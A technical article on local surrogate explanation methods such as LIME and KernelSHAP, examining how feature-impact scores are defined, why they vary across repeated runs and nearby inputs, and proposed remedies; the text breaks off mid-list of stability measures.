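# Feature-impact scores from local surrogate models and their stability across nearby inputs

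## How a local surrogate model scores each feature

A local surrogate is a simple model, usually a linear one, that an analyst fits to imitate a complex model around a single input, in order to explain the complex model's prediction for that input. For example, a bank may have a model that estimates a loan applicant's probability of repayment from several dozen facts, called features, and a loan officer may want to know which features affected the prediction most for one applicant. A linear surrogate has one coefficient per feature. From these coefficients the analyst derives feature-impact scores, which are meant to express how much each feature mattered to the prediction.

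The method treats the complex model as a black box, so the analyst only needs to submit inputs and read the predictions. The model's internals are sometimes secret; more often they are open to inspection but consist of millions of numbers that a person cannot interpret. Because the method uses only predictions, it also works for any kind of model.

*What Makes a Good Explanation?* (Subhash, Chen and colleagues, 2022) observes that users often assume an explanation for one input, such as a set of feature scores, also applies to inputs that look similar. Whether they are right matters because, as *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (2025) argues on theoretical grounds, an explanation at a single point permits no conclusion about a complex model unless the developer also asserts that the model is simple or that the explanation is stable nearby.

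### From one input to a fitted model

*Understanding surrogate explanations* (Poyiadzi, Renard and colleagues, 2021) describes four steps that most of these methods share. The analyst generates inputs near the one to explain, gets the black box's prediction for each, optionally gives closer inputs more weight, and fits a readable model to the predictions. The methods differ mainly in how they sample and weight the inputs. The analyst fits the surrogate to the bank model's predictions rather than to whether applicants repaid, so a surrogate that fits well reproduces the model's mistakes.

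The best-known version is LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations), which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) introduced in *Why Should I Trust You?*. LIME first converts the input x into x′, a list of ones and zeros that a person can interpret. For a text, each position stands for a word, with 1 for present and 0 for absent. For an image, each position stands for a patch of similar pixels, and 0 means the patch is greyed out. LIME then changes random subsets of the ones to zeros. It converts each altered list z′ back into a text or image z and runs the black box on z to get a prediction. After a few thousand rounds, the analyst has a table of altered lists and their predictions.

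The surrogate is the solution of a minimisation problem:

ξ(x) = argmin over g in G of [ L(f, g, πₓ) + Ω(g) ]

Here f is the black-box model, G is a family of readable models, and g is a candidate from that family. L measures how badly g imitates f near x, and Ω(g) is a penalty for complexity. For linear surrogates Ribeiro and colleagues use a weighted sum of squared errors:

L(f, g, πₓ) = Σ πₓ(z) · (f(z) − g(z′))², with πₓ(z) = exp(−D(x, z)² / σ²)

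D is a distance, and σ, the kernel width, controls the size of the neighbourhood. A sample has weight 1 if it is identical to x, 0.37 at distance σ, and 0.02 at 2σ, so errors at 2σ or beyond hardly affect the fit. The penalty Ω limits the surrogate to at most K non-zero coefficients. Since an exact search for the best K features is intractable, LIME selects them with the lasso, a form of regression that pushes weak coefficients to zero, and then refits their coefficients by least squares.

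This procedure does not guarantee that the surrogate imitates the black box well. Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge that if the black box is highly non-linear even close to x, there may be no faithful linear explanation. The on/off representation also cannot express some behaviours. In their example, a model labels sepia-toned pictures "retro", which no list of present and absent patches can explain.

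### The additive form and KernelSHAP

A year later Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, pointed out that LIME and five other methods all produce a surrogate of the same shape:

g(z′) = φ₀ + φ₁z′₁ + φ₂z′₂ + … + φ_M z′_M

Each z′ᵢ is 1 if feature i is present and 0 if it is absent, φᵢ is the feature's score, and φ₀ is the baseline prediction with every feature absent. A black box usually cannot accept an input with missing values, so "absent" must be defined, for example as "set to a reference value" or "averaged over a set of reference inputs".

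Lundberg and Lee then impose three conditions. The scores and φ₀ must add up to the black box's prediction for x (local accuracy). A feature that is missing from x must score zero. And if the black box changes so that a feature's effect grows or stays the same regardless of which other features are present, that feature's score must not fall. The only scores that meet all three conditions are the Shapley values from cooperative game theory, which divide a joint payoff among players. The Shapley value of feature i is the average change in the prediction when i is added to the input, taken over all possible orders of adding the features one at a time.

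Going through every order is hopeless with more than about twenty features. KernelSHAP gets the same values from a regression like LIME's, with no complexity penalty and with this weight for each pattern:

π(z′) = (M − 1) / [ C(M, |z′|) · |z′| · (M − |z′|) ]

|z′| is the number of features present and C(M, |z′|) is the number of patterns with that many. The weight is infinite for the full pattern and for the empty one, which forces the surrogate to be exact at both. In practice KernelSHAP samples only some of the patterns, so its output is an estimate. The formula is also symmetric: a pattern with nearly everything absent counts for as much as a pattern with nearly everything present. LIME's kernel favours samples close to x, and KernelSHAP's does not.

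A toy model from Lundberg and Lee's user study shows how much the scores depend on the kernel. The model gives a sickness score of 2 to a patient with both fever and cough, 5 to a patient with exactly one of them, and 0 to a patient with neither. For a patient with both, adding fever first raises the score from 0 to 5, and adding cough then lowers it to 2, a change of −3. The roles swap in the other order, so each symptom averages (5 − 3)/2 = 1, and the two averages add up to the patient's score of 2. LIME's weighted regression with a very narrow kernel instead gives each symptom −3, because the pattern with both symptoms absent gets almost no weight and the surrogate fits the other three. If the kernel is wide enough to weight all four patterns equally, each coefficient is +1, but the surrogate predicts 4 for this patient instead of 2, which violates the local-accuracy condition.

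Both +1 and −3 are valid. Removing one symptom would raise this patient's score by 3, and the two symptoms together add 2 compared with a healthy person's score.

*Which Explanation Should I Choose?* (2022) shows that eight popular methods, including LIME, KernelSHAP and several based on the model's gradients, all approximate the black box locally and differ only in neighbourhood and loss function. It also proves that no method can be the best in every neighbourhood. In their survey of the field, *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, Sarpong and Commey (2026) conclude that every attribution method makes assumptions, and that when two methods with different assumptions disagree, the disagreement reflects those assumptions and not the model.

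### Four quantities that go by the name of score

The simplest score is the slope, which is a feature's coefficient in a linear surrogate on the original feature values. It gives the change in prediction per unit of the feature. Slopes depend on units, so income in thousands of dollars has a slope a thousand times that of income in dollars. They also don't show where the input lies. Where the black box is locally flat, the slope is close to zero, even if the feature did a lot to raise the prediction to that level. Sarpong and Commey list this among the known failings of slope-based scores.

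Multiplying the slope by the feature's value gives a score that is called gradient × input when the slope is taken directly from the model. *Feature Attribution from First Principles* (Taimeskhanov and Garreau, 2025) describes gradient × input as capturing both how large the feature is and how sensitive the prediction is to it. The product compares the feature's value with zero, which may be sensible for a count of missed payments but not for a body temperature in Celsius.

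A more general score makes the comparison explicit. The contribution of a feature is its slope times the distance between its value and a stated reference value:

contributionᵢ = wᵢ · (xᵢ − rᵢ)

Lundberg and Lee show that for a linear model with independent features, each feature's Shapley value is exactly its slope times its distance from a reference, where the reference is the feature's average. Taimeskhanov and Garreau extend this to smooth models and to any scoring method that is linear in the model, gives zero to features the model ignores, and divides the difference f(x) − f(r) among the features. They prove that each score equals slope times distance from the reference r, plus a remainder that vanishes when the model is linear. They also show that requiring such a division without fixing a reference leads to a contradiction, so r must be chosen.

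Sarpong and Commey use the model f = x₁·x₂ at the input (1, 1) to show how the choice of reference affects the scores. They apply Integrated Gradients, which averages the slope for each feature along the straight line from the reference to the input, then multiplies it by that feature's difference from the reference. With reference (0, 0), each feature scores ½. With reference (1, 0), x₁ scores 0 and x₂ scores 1, because only x₂ differs from the reference.

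The remaining kind of score compares the black box's output with a feature present and with it absent. The simplest version is occlusion, in which the analyst replaces one feature, queries the black box again and records the difference. The coefficients in LIME's text and image explanations and in KernelSHAP also compare presence with absence, but they combine results from many patterns of features switched on and off.

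For tables of numbers, LIME uses a different switch. It divides each feature into bins, four per feature by default according to *Explaining the Explainer* (2020), and sets the switch to 1 when a sampled value falls in the same bin as the input's value. The score then applies to a statement such as "income lies between 0.50 and 0.75". *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME* (2020) stresses this difference between scoring a feature and scoring its membership of an interval. A positive bin score does not imply that a higher income would raise the prediction, since a model that gives higher predictions for middle incomes than for low or high ones would produce the same positive score.

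### One surrogate, two neighbours

Suppose that x₁ is an applicant's income and x₂ the applicant's debt, each on a scale from 0 to 1, and that a surrogate for the bank's model reads

g(x) = 0.2 + 0.6·x₁ − 0.3·x₂

Applicants A = (0.55, 0.20) and B = (0.45, 0.20) have the same debt and only slightly different incomes. The surrogate predicts 0.47 for A and 0.41 for B. The table gives their scores under each definition, with income before debt. The last row is for the case where the bank's model follows the formula exactly, incomes and debts are independent and spread evenly from 0 to 1, and each feature has four equal-width bins.

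| Score | A | B | Larger in size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slope | (0.6, −0.3) | (0.6, −0.3) | income |
| Slope × value (reference zero) | (0.33, −0.06) | (0.27, −0.06) | income |
| Slope × distance from (0.5, 0.4) | (0.03, 0.06) | (−0.03, 0.06) | debt |
| In its bin or not | (0.10, 0.15) | (−0.10, 0.15) | debt |

The slopes are identical. With zero as the reference, the income contribution drops a little from A to B and nothing else changes. If the reference is instead (0.5, 0.4), perhaps because that is the average applicant, the income contribution changes sign between the neighbours, because A earns slightly more than average and B slightly less. The reference also affects the ranking. For both applicants, income contributes more than debt in magnitude when the reference is zero, but less when it is the average applicant. The sign of the debt contribution depends on the reference too, since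 a debt of 0.20 counts against an applicant compared with no debt but in their favour compared with a debt of 0.4.

All these numbers come from the same fitted model, with no sampling noise, and the bank's model treats the two applicants the same way. Whether the explanation is "stable" between A and B therefore depends on which score is used.

The measure of change also matters. A and B are 0.10 apart, and their contributions differ by 0.06 under either reference, because the reference cancels in the subtraction. Dividing the change in scores by the distance between inputs therefore gives 0.6 in both cases and does not show the change of sign. A percentage measure gives an 18 per cent fall in the income contribution under the zero reference and a 200 per cent fall under the other. The bin score would be the same for applicants with incomes of 0.55 and 0.70, but it jumps from 0.10 to −0.10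 between incomes of 0.501 and 0.499 because the edge of a bin lies between them.

### The region an explanation is meant to cover

Every local surrogate has an explanation region, the set of inputs for which it is meant to be valid, but users seldom see where that region ends. In LIME's original form, the region is a weighted neighbourhood of x with no boundary. Samples count for less the further they are from x, and the output doesn't show the distance at which the surrogate stops being usable.

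The size of the neighbourhood can determine whether a score is positive or negative. Poyiadzi and colleagues sampled 2,000 points from spheres of various sizes around one input and fitted a logistic regression (a linear model for yes/no predictions) to a neural network's output inside each sphere. One feature's coefficient was positive in the largest sphere but negative in smaller ones, where the surrogate was also more accurate. Their data were artificial and two-dimensional, so the experiment doesn't show how common such reversals are.

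*Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME* proves that, with binned features, least-squares fitting and a large sample, the coefficients approach values that depend only on which bins the input falls into. Inputs that fall into the same bin for every feature therefore share one explanation, which covers a box-shaped region with sharp boundaries.

A surrogate's region can also follow the shape of the model. A neural network built from rectified linear units, which pass on positive signals and otherwise output zero, divides the input space into many flat-sided pieces and is exactly linear on each. Within one piece, the slopes are constant and a linear surrogate can match the network perfectly. An analyst can also divide the input space into cells, for instance with a decision tree, and fit one surrogate to each cell. MAPLE, a method that Sarpong and Commey describe, falls between a partition and a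 weighted neighbourhood. It uses the structure of a tree ensemble to select the training points that count as near the input, then fits a linear model to them. Some recent methods instead certify that the explanation meets a stated standard within a cube around the input.

These regions do not coincide. Applicants A and B might be in the same linear piece of the bank's model but in different bins. Income would then have the same weight in the model for both applicants, even though their bin scores have opposite signs.

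### What there is to measure

There are two ways to explain a neighbouring input. A carried-over explanation is the surrogate for one input, applied unchanged to another. A recomputed explanation is a new surrogate, fitted to fresh samples around the neighbour. The example of A and B used a carried-over surrogate, so their slopes agreed by construction, and that agreement is no evidence about the bank's model. We need to check whether a carried-over explanation is still correct at B, but with a recomputed one we first need to check whether the new scores resemble the old. Carrying over an explanation is attractive because recomputing can be slow. In 2016, Ribeiro and colleagues needed about ten minutes to explain one prediction of an image network.

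Repeat-run consistency is how similar the scores are when the analyst explains the same input several times. The coefficients vary because each run draws new samples. Ribeiro and colleagues described LIME as fairly robust to this noise because distant samples have little weight, but *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) identifies the sampling step as a source of uncertainty that users should not overlook.

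Neighbour stability is how similar the scores are when recomputed for nearby inputs. Subhash and colleagues collect several formulas for it. One takes the largest change in the scores within a given radius, another takes the largest ratio of that change to the distance moved, and a third takes the average change, which a few isolated jumps do not dominate. Poor repeat-run consistency alone lowers measured neighbour stability. If two runs on input A disagree, a run on A and a run on a nearby input B will probably disagree too, even where the black box treats A and B alike.

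The literature uses these terms inconsistently. Subhash and colleagues found that what one paper calls robustness, another calls stability or even fidelity. Lundberg and Lee use "consistency" for a condition on how scores respond when the model changes and the input stays fixed. KernelSHAP can satisfy this condition while giving nearby inputs very different scores. In Sarpong and Commey's survey, "stability" is a bound on how fast scores change from input to input. *Context-Adaptive Inference* (Yao, Jia and colleagues, 2026) uses "stability" for variation both across random seeds and under small changes to the input.

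Fidelity is a property of the surrogate's predictions: how closely they match the black box's. Yao and colleagues give a local version of the familiar R² from statistics,

R² = 1 − Σ wᵢ(fᵢ − gᵢ)² / Σ wᵢ(fᵢ − f̄)²

where fᵢ and gᵢ are the two models' predictions for sample i, wᵢ is its weight, and f̄ is the weighted average of the black box's predictions. A value of 1 means perfect imitation, and 0 means that the surrogate does no better than predicting the average everywhere. Faithfulness is a property of the scores: whether they reflect how the black box actually uses the features. Many authors treat the two as one, including Ribeiro and colleagues and Subhash and colleagues, but they can come apart. If income and savings rise and fall together in every sample, and the black box uses only income, then a surrogate that gives all the weight to savings predicts perfectly and scores both features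 wrongly.

Coverage is the share of inputs that one or more explanations account for within a stated error. Yao and colleagues use the word in nearly this sense, for the fraction of test cases with an acceptable local fit. Poyiadzi and colleagues use it for the size of the region, which they measure by the radius of the sphere. A surrogate fitted to a very large sphere but predicting badly over most of it has high coverage by their definition and low coverage by the first.

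## The case that unstable scores are estimation error

LIME may give two similar applicants different scores only because it drew different random samples for each. On this view, the score is a fixed quantity, and each run estimates it from too few samples. Similarly, a poll of 50 voters can put a different candidate ahead each day even if no voter changes their mind. The remedy is to draw more samples, just as a pollster would ask more voters.

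If we replace the sum of weighted errors in LIME's regression with the average over every sample LIME could have drawn, the regression has a single solution, β, which depends on the black box, the input and LIME's settings, but not on chance. A run with n samples estimates β, and the estimate approaches β as n grows. Damien Garreau and Ulrike von Luxburg prove this for tables in *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME*, and *What does LIME really see in images?* (2021) proves it for images. In both results, the number of samples needed grows with 1/ε², where ε is the error we accept, so halving the error takes four times as many samples.

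These guarantees are too loose to help an analyst choose how many samples to draw. For a table with ten features, LIME's default settings and a black box whose predictions lie between 0 and 1, the analyst would need about 10²⁰ samples, by the formula for tables, to be 95 per cent sure that the scores are within 0.1 of β. In practice LIME does much better. When Garreau and von Luxburg ran it 100 times on linear models with 10 and 20 features, with 5,000 samples per run, the scores clustered around the values their theory predicts.

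If estimation error caused all of the instability, neighbouring inputs would have nearly the same β, and their scores would converge as we drew more samples. So we need to know how much of the variation comes from sampling and whether β itself changes between neighbours.

### Three sources of uncertainty

*Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (Zhang and colleagues) separates three sources of uncertainty in LIME explanations: sampling variance when LIME explains the same input repeatedly, sensitivity to settings such as the number of samples and their distance from the input, and variation across inputs in how credible the explanation makes the black box look. Zhang and colleagues looked for all three by running LIME many times and counting how often it selected each feature.

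Their first test used artificial data with eight features. A decision tree split the data into six groups, and in each group three of the eight features determined the label. They trained a random forest, chose one input from each group, ran LIME 100 times on each input and recorded the top three features. The selection varied from run to run. LIME also tended to select the three features that the tree used to split the data, even where other features determined the label within the group. When they drew samples for one such input with a tenth of the usual standard deviation, LIME recovered the three features that mattered locally.

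More samples would have reduced the variation between runs, but they would not have corrected the selection. With the wider sampling, LIME estimated a different quantity, which describes the whole data set better than it describes the group. One weakness of the test is its assumption that the forest learned the rule behind the data, when it may have learned something else.

To examine differences between inputs, Zhang and colleagues trained a classifier that distinguished newsgroup posts about electronics from posts about cryptography with 92 per cent accuracy. For one post, LIME selected the sensible clues "crypto", "sternlight" and "netcom" in every run. For another, it selected mostly uninformative words. This may reflect a real weakness of the classifier, in which case no improvement in sampling should remove it.

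They also found a case with little uncertainty of any kind. They trained a random forest to imitate COMPAS, a commercial system that rates the risk that a defendant will reoffend, and ran LIME 50 times on each of two people whom COMPAS rated high-risk. LIME consistently selected the same five features for both, including race, age and number of prior offences. Two people with the same rating are weak evidence about neighbours in general, but the result shows that LIME can be consistent at ordinary sample sizes.

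### How LIME explains a row of a table

Whether β changes between neighbours depends on how LIME uses the input. For a table of continuous features, the default procedure has five steps.

1. LIME finds the quartiles of each feature in a set of training data and uses them as the edges of four bins. It records the mean and standard deviation of the training values in each bin.
2. To create a sample, it picks one of the four bins for each feature, with equal probability. It then draws a value inside that bin from a normal distribution with the bin's mean and standard deviation, cut off at the bin's edges. It treats every feature separately, so the samples ignore correlations between features.
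3. It sets a feature's switch to 1 if the sampled value shares the input's bin.
4. It gives the sample the weight exp(−m / 2ν²), where m is the number of switches at 0 and ν is the kernel width. By default ν² is 0.75 times the number of features.
5. It queries the black box for 5,000 samples and fits a weighted linear regression of the predictions on the switches, with a small ridge penalty, which is a penalty on the squared size of the coefficients.

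The default weights hardly make this procedure local. A sample that falls outside the input's bin on every feature still has a weight of exp(−1/1.5) = 0.51, about half that of a sample that shares all the input's bins.

The input x enters only at step 3, through the question of which bins it occupies. The bin edges come from the training data. The sampled values come from the bins and the random draws, so the black box's predictions for them do not depend on x either. The weights depend only on the switches. If b(x) is the list of bins that x occupies, the scores are therefore a function of b(x) and the random draws alone. For two inputs x and x′ in the same box it follows that

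E[scores for x] = E[scores for x′] whenever b(x) = b(x′)

Any difference between the scores of two inputs in the same box is noise, and more samples will remove it. The expected scores of two inputs in different boxes can differ, however close the inputs are.

### Ages 39 and 41

Suppose the bank's model adds 0.01 to the predicted probability of repayment for every year of age, whatever the other features are. The bins for age are 20–30, 30–40, 40–50 and 50–60, and the samples are spread evenly within each. The results of Garreau and von Luxburg then imply that the expected age score is the average effect of age in the applicant's bin minus its average effect in the other three. For an applicant aged 39, that is 0.01 × (35 − 41.7) = −0.067.

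| Age | Bin | Effect of age on the prediction, compared with age 40 | Expected age score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 31 | 30–40 | −0.09 | −0.067 |
| 39 | 30–40 | −0.01 | −0.067 |
| 41 | 40–50 | +0.01 | +0.067 |
| 49 | 40–50 | +0.09 | +0.067 |

The prediction rises by 0.08 between 31 and 39 while the expected score stays the same, but it rises by only 0.02 between 39 and 41, where the score jumps by 0.13 and changes sign. If the black box's predictions typically differ from the surrogate's by 0.2, the sampling error of each score is about 0.007 with 5,000 samples and 0.0007 with 500,000. Using a hundred times as many samples therefore brings the scores at 31 and 39 closer together but does not shrink the jump between 39 and 41.

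The scores of other features can change at the same bin edge. Moving from age 39 to 41 changes the weight of each sample, which changes the income score if the effect of income depends on age. With ten features and the default settings, this change is usually small because one mismatched bin lowers a sample's weight by only about 6 per cent.

### Checking the derivation

Garreau and von Luxburg reach the same conclusion from an explicit formula for β. To test it, they explained a model of wine quality at one input, then at other inputs from the same box. After allowing for sampling noise, they could not distinguish the scores. They suggest that jumps at bin edges could account for the instability between nearby inputs that Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola reported in 2018.

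Their formula requires a black box with bounded predictions, a regression without the ridge penalty, and an input within the range of the training data. In practice, omitting the penalty makes little difference for tabular data. With 5,000 samples, the default penalty produced scores that matched those of ordinary least squares, and the scores changed visibly only when they made the penalty a thousand times larger. The argument about boxes also holds with the penalty, since the penalty acts on the same switches and predictions for every input in the box.

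The choice of weights matters more. *Explaining the Explainer*, an earlier analysis by the same two researchers, weights each sample by its ordinary distance from the input instead of by the number of mismatched bins. The weights then depend on exactly where the input lies, so two applicants aged 31 and 39 have different expected scores. Turning off the binning has the same effect. Some other software chooses the bins separately for each input, which makes the derivation fail at its first step.

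The analysis also shows that a perfectly estimated score can mislead. For a linear model and evenly spread data, an odd number of bins puts an input near the centre of the range into a middle bin, where the feature's average value is the same as across the other bins. The expected score is then zero, whatever the feature's true coefficient. When Garreau and von Luxburg changed the number of bins from four to five for a linear model with ten features, all ten scores fell to nearly zero. They also trained a tree on a function that is flat except for one bump. At inputs far from the bump, where the model is flat, a feature still received a high score if its value fell in the same bin as the bump. More samples would not fix either problem, because neither is caused by estimation error.

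### Five remedies

Researchers who blame unstable scores on estimation error have tried to eliminate random sampling, draw enough samples, or make each sample more informative.

DLIME (Zafar and Khan, 2019), designed for medical diagnosis, does not use random samples. It sorts the training data into clusters by repeatedly merging the most similar groups, finds the training point closest to the input, and fits a linear regression to all the points in that point's cluster. The same input therefore always gets the same explanation. Zafar and Khan ran LIME and DLIME ten times each on one patient from each of three medical data sets. They compared the selected features by Jaccard distance, which is 0 for identical sets and 1 for sets with nothing in common. LIME's average distance ranged from 0.09 to 0.58, depending on the data and the black-box model. DLIME's was necessarily 0 in every case.

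DLIME avoids variation between runs but uses a cruder neighbourhood. All three data sets had only two clusters, so the neighbourhood can cover a large part of the data. One data set had 20 features and only 80 usable patients, a fifth of whom were held out for testing, which leaves very little data for a regression. Zafar and Khan acknowledge that small data sets may make the surrogate less accurate. Two nearby patients on opposite sides of the border between clusters also get surrogates fitted to entirely different people.

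Zhou, Hooker and Wang (2021), in *S-LIME*, keep the random samples and test whether there are enough of them. They address the version of LIME that selects a few features with the lasso. The algorithm adds one feature at a time, choosing the one that correlates most strongly with whatever the surrogate has not yet explained. If the two leading candidates have nearly equal correlations, another set of samples could easily reverse their order. S-LIME accepts the leader only if

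ĉ₁ − ĉ₂ > Z · √(2v / n)

Here ĉ₁ and ĉ₂ are the two estimated correlations, v measures how much their difference varies from sample to sample, and Z is 1.645 for a 5 per cent chance of reversal. The factor of 2 accounts for noise in both the present run and a hypothetical repeat. If the test fails, the formula also gives the number of samples to draw next. For example, if 1,000 samples give an estimated 20 per cent chance of reversal, S-LIME would start again with about 3,800.

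Zhou and colleagues used LIME to explain one prediction of a random forest for breast cancer 100 times, with 1,000 samples and five features per explanation. LIME consistently selected only three features, and their order varied from run to run. Zhou and colleagues note that no number of samples will settle the order of two features that matter equally, so S-LIME needs a cap on the number of samples. S-LIME's test also covers only which features enter the surrogate, so their coefficients may still be unstable.

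*BayLIME* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2020) combines the samples with prior knowledge, such as scores from another explanation method. In the simplest Bayesian regression, with one feature, the result is a weighted average of the prior guess and the estimate from the samples, and the samples get more weight as their number grows. If both count equally, the variation between runs halves, but half of any error in the prior guess remains. Zhao and colleagues report that BayLIME gives more consistent explanations than LIME over repeated runs and is less sensitive to the kernel width. Consistency alone cannot show that the prior was right, since ignoring the samples and always returning the prior would also give perfectly consistent scores.

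In *OptiLIME*, Visani, Bagli and Chesani (2020) found on a one-dimensional curve that a wider kernel makes the slopes more consistent between runs but lowers the surrogate's R², its fidelity to the black box. Their method lets the analyst set a minimum R² and searches for the widest kernel that achieves it. They also advise dropping the ridge penalty, because the black box always gives the same prediction for the same input, so there is no noise for the penalty to suppress. If the black box were exactly linear, an unpenalised regression on the original features would recover the same slopes from any adequate set of samples. The slopes vary because the black box is curved and each run samples it at different points.

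Visani and colleagues applied OptiLIME, with a target R² of 0.9, to a model that predicts the risk of death from 79 clinical features. An additional year of age raised the predicted risk by 3.56 points for a 65-year-old patient and by 0.79 for a 49-year-old. The younger patient's surrogate needed a narrower kernel to reach the target, and its scores were less stable. Because the two surrogates average over regions of different width, the gap between 3.56 and 0.79 may reflect both that difference and a real difference in the model. A wider kernel reduces the noise but also changes the quantity that LIME estimates.

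*GLIME* (Tan, Tian and Li, 2023) presents a method, developed mainly for images, that changes how LIME samples. LIME greys out each image patch with probability one half and then gives heavily altered images a low weight. At the default kernel width of 0.25, and with 20 patches, an image with half its patches grey has a weight of about 10⁻⁷⁰. Even one grey patch reduces the weight to 10⁻⁷. A run of 2,000 samples has only a 4 per cent chance of containing any image with at most one grey patch. With almost no weight on the data, the ridge penalty dominates the regression and pushes every score towards zero, and the order of the small scores that remain is largely due to chance. For tables, the weights never fall below about one half under the defaults, so this diagnosis does not apply.

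The binomial version of GLIME draws samples of greyed-out patches with probability proportional to LIME's weights, so that every sample counts equally. With unlimited samples, it gives the same scores as LIME. Another version adds Gaussian noise to the image. It needs no grey reference image, but its scores reflect the effect of small changes rather than the difference between present and absent patches. Tan and colleagues tested both versions on 100 photographs with ten random seeds each, and measured the overlap of the top 20 patches with the Jaccard index, which is 1 for identical sets. At the default width, LIME's index was about 0.4 even with more than 2,000 samples. Both versions of GLIME gave stable explanations with 200 to 400 samples.

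The sampling formula casts doubt on the binomial result at the default width, where it makes a patch grey about once in nine million draws. For an image with 40 patches, 400 samples involve only 16,000 draws, so almost certainly all 400 are the unaltered photograph. A regression on 400 identical photographs cannot distinguish the patches, and it gives the same scores for every seed. If the experiment followed the formula as printed, the binomial version's consistency at this width is not evidence that its scores are accurate. The Gaussian version does not have this problem.

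### Which remedies remain in use as baselines

Of the five, GLIME features most clearly in recent comparisons. *ABLE* (Khadka, Lei and colleagues, 2025) compares its own method with LIME and three of its variants, GLIME, USLIME and CALIME. ABLE fits the surrogate to pairs of points on either side of the black box's decision boundary. Across 18 combinations of data set and neural network, it had the best stability in 12 and tied with the best competitor in 4. The paper discusses DLIME as related work but does not test it.

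*Enhancing LIME using Neural Decision Trees* (Bouyahia and Kalogeratos, 2026) lists all five remedies in a table of LIME variants, with a drawback for each: DLIME may miss subtle patterns, S-LIME's benefit depends on the type of black box, a wrong prior can bias BayLIME, OptiLIME is slow, and GLIME still relies on a simple surrogate. The paper compares its own method with LIME's traditional surrogates, such as linear models and decision trees. Plain LIME remains the main point of comparison in both papers, ten years after its publication, though two papers are too few to establish what the whole field does.

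### Why repetition says nothing about neighbours

An analyst could match DLIME's Jaccard distance of 0 by running ordinary LIME with a fixed random seed, so that every run draws the same samples. The error would remain, but repeated runs would no longer reveal it. MASALA's scores also agree within a region by design, because the method assigns one set of scores to the whole region.

A method can give the same scores every time it is run on one input and still give unrelated scores to two nearby inputs. Bouyahia and Kalogeratos therefore measure the two properties separately, calling consistency across repeated runs "stability" and consistency across nearby inputs "regularity". Other studies also compare the two kinds of variation directly. Khadka and colleagues define stability as robustness to both a new seed and a small change in the input, so a high value on a test of both does not show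 which kind of variation has fallen.

With a fixed seed, LIME for tables gives the applicants aged 31 and 39 the same scores, with the same sampling error, if their other features fall in the same bins. It still gives the applicants aged 39 and 41 age scores with opposite signs.

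## The case that scores should change as much as the model does

*On the Robustness of Interpretability Methods* (Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola, 2018) requires similar inputs to get similar explanations, so the opposite age scores of these two applicants would count as a failure. The second view of instability amends that requirement so that the scores of two neighbours should differ as much as the black box's behaviour does. A large difference in scores is then a fault only if the black box behaves similarly at both inputs, and identical scores are a fault if it doesn't.

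Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola give two reasons for their requirement. First, an explanation must stay roughly constant near a point to be valid around that point and not only at it. Second, the surrogate can replace the black box only in a region where the surrogate hardly changes.

They measure stability with a local Lipschitz estimate, named after a mathematical condition that limits how fast a function can change. If s(x) is the list of scores for input x, then

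L̂(x) = max over x′ within ε of x of ‖s(x) − s(x′)‖ / ‖x − x′‖

where ‖·‖ is ordinary straight-line length. L̂ is the largest change in the scores per unit of distance, and it is zero if every neighbour has the same scores. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola name no value that counts as good enough and use L̂ only to compare methods. For categorical data, where tiny changes make no sense, they take the maximum over real neighbours from the test set.

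When LIME uses bins, L̂ has no upper limit. The age score jumps by 0.13 at 40, so the ratio of score change to age change is 0.67 per year between 39.9 and 40.1, and 6.7 between 39.99 and 40.01. Sampling noise also makes the ratio grow without limit, because two runs still give different scores when their inputs are almost identical. *Measuring Explainer Stability via Attribution Separability* (2026) proposes running the explainer repeatedly and measuring how much the distributions of each feature's scores overlap.

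### What happened under small changes

Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola compared seven methods with ε = 0.1. LIME, SHAP and occlusion query the black box with altered inputs. The other four use a neural network's internals: saliency maps (the plain slopes), gradient × input, Integrated Gradients, and layer-wise relevance propagation, which passes the output score back through the layers. They used an automatic search to look for each input's worst neighbour, computing up to 200 explanations per input, but only 40 for LIME and SHAP, which are slower. The search therefore had fewer chances to find a bad neighbour for these two methods.

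For tabular data, they trained random forests on standard data sets and explained a sample of test inputs with LIME and SHAP. In the Boston housing data, the search found two nearly identical inputs with considerably different explanations. For handwritten digits, they added slight random noise to an image. The network's confidence barely changed, but the explanations varied, those of LIME and occlusion most of all. They also searched for the worst neighbour of a photograph of a dog under the saliency method. The altered photograph looked the same, and the network gave the correct breed a probability of 0.7307 instead of 0.7308, yet the two saliency maps were very different. They concluded that most methods are not robust, and that methods that alter the input are less robust than those that use gradients.

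Some of this instability may come from the models. A random forest averages decision trees, and a tree's prediction stays constant until a feature crosses a threshold, then jumps. Correct scores may have to change there too. In another of their examples, with artificial two-dimensional data, LIME and SHAP gave stable scores for a linear classifier and unstable ones for a neural network. The dog photograph is also inconclusive, because a model can make the same prediction for two inputs and have very different slopes at them.

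### When the model itself changes

Suppose each unit of income adds 0.9 to the bank model's prediction below an income of 0.5, and only 0.1 above it. The slope for debt is −0.3 everywhere. Applicants A and B have incomes of 0.55 and 0.45 and equal debts. Their predictions are only 0.05 apart, but the correct income slopes are 0.1 for A and 0.9 for B. The slopes differ by 0.8 over a distance of 0.10, so the Lipschitz ratio is 8. An explainer that gave both applicants an income slope of 0.5 would have a perfect ratio of 0, but both slopes would be wrong by 0.4.

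If an explainer returns the exact slopes of a smooth model, L̂ measures how sharply the model curves near x, so a poor value is not evidence against the explainer.

Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola anticipated this objection. They imagine an image classifier that relies partly on background noise, more for some images than for others. They argue that whether the explanation should include the noise depends on its purpose. Someone who wants to learn about the phenomenon behind the data needs only the features that the model uses consistently, so the explanation should be at least as stable as the model, perhaps more so. The amended requirement better suits a developer who is debugging the classifier and needs to see every influence, including erratic ones.

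### Dividing by the change in the model

Agarwal, Johnson and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking Stability for Attribution-Based Explanations*, object that the Lipschitz estimate assumes the model behaves the same way at similar inputs. In their toy example, a small neural network assigns a point and its neighbours to the same class, but its internal representation of some neighbours resembles that of the other class. They propose three measures with the same numerator, the relative change in the scores:

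- Relative input stability: max of ‖(s(x) − s(x′)) / s(x)‖ / ‖(x − x′) / x‖
- Relative representation stability: max of ‖(s(x) − s(x′)) / s(x)‖ / ‖(R(x) − R(x′)) / R(x)‖
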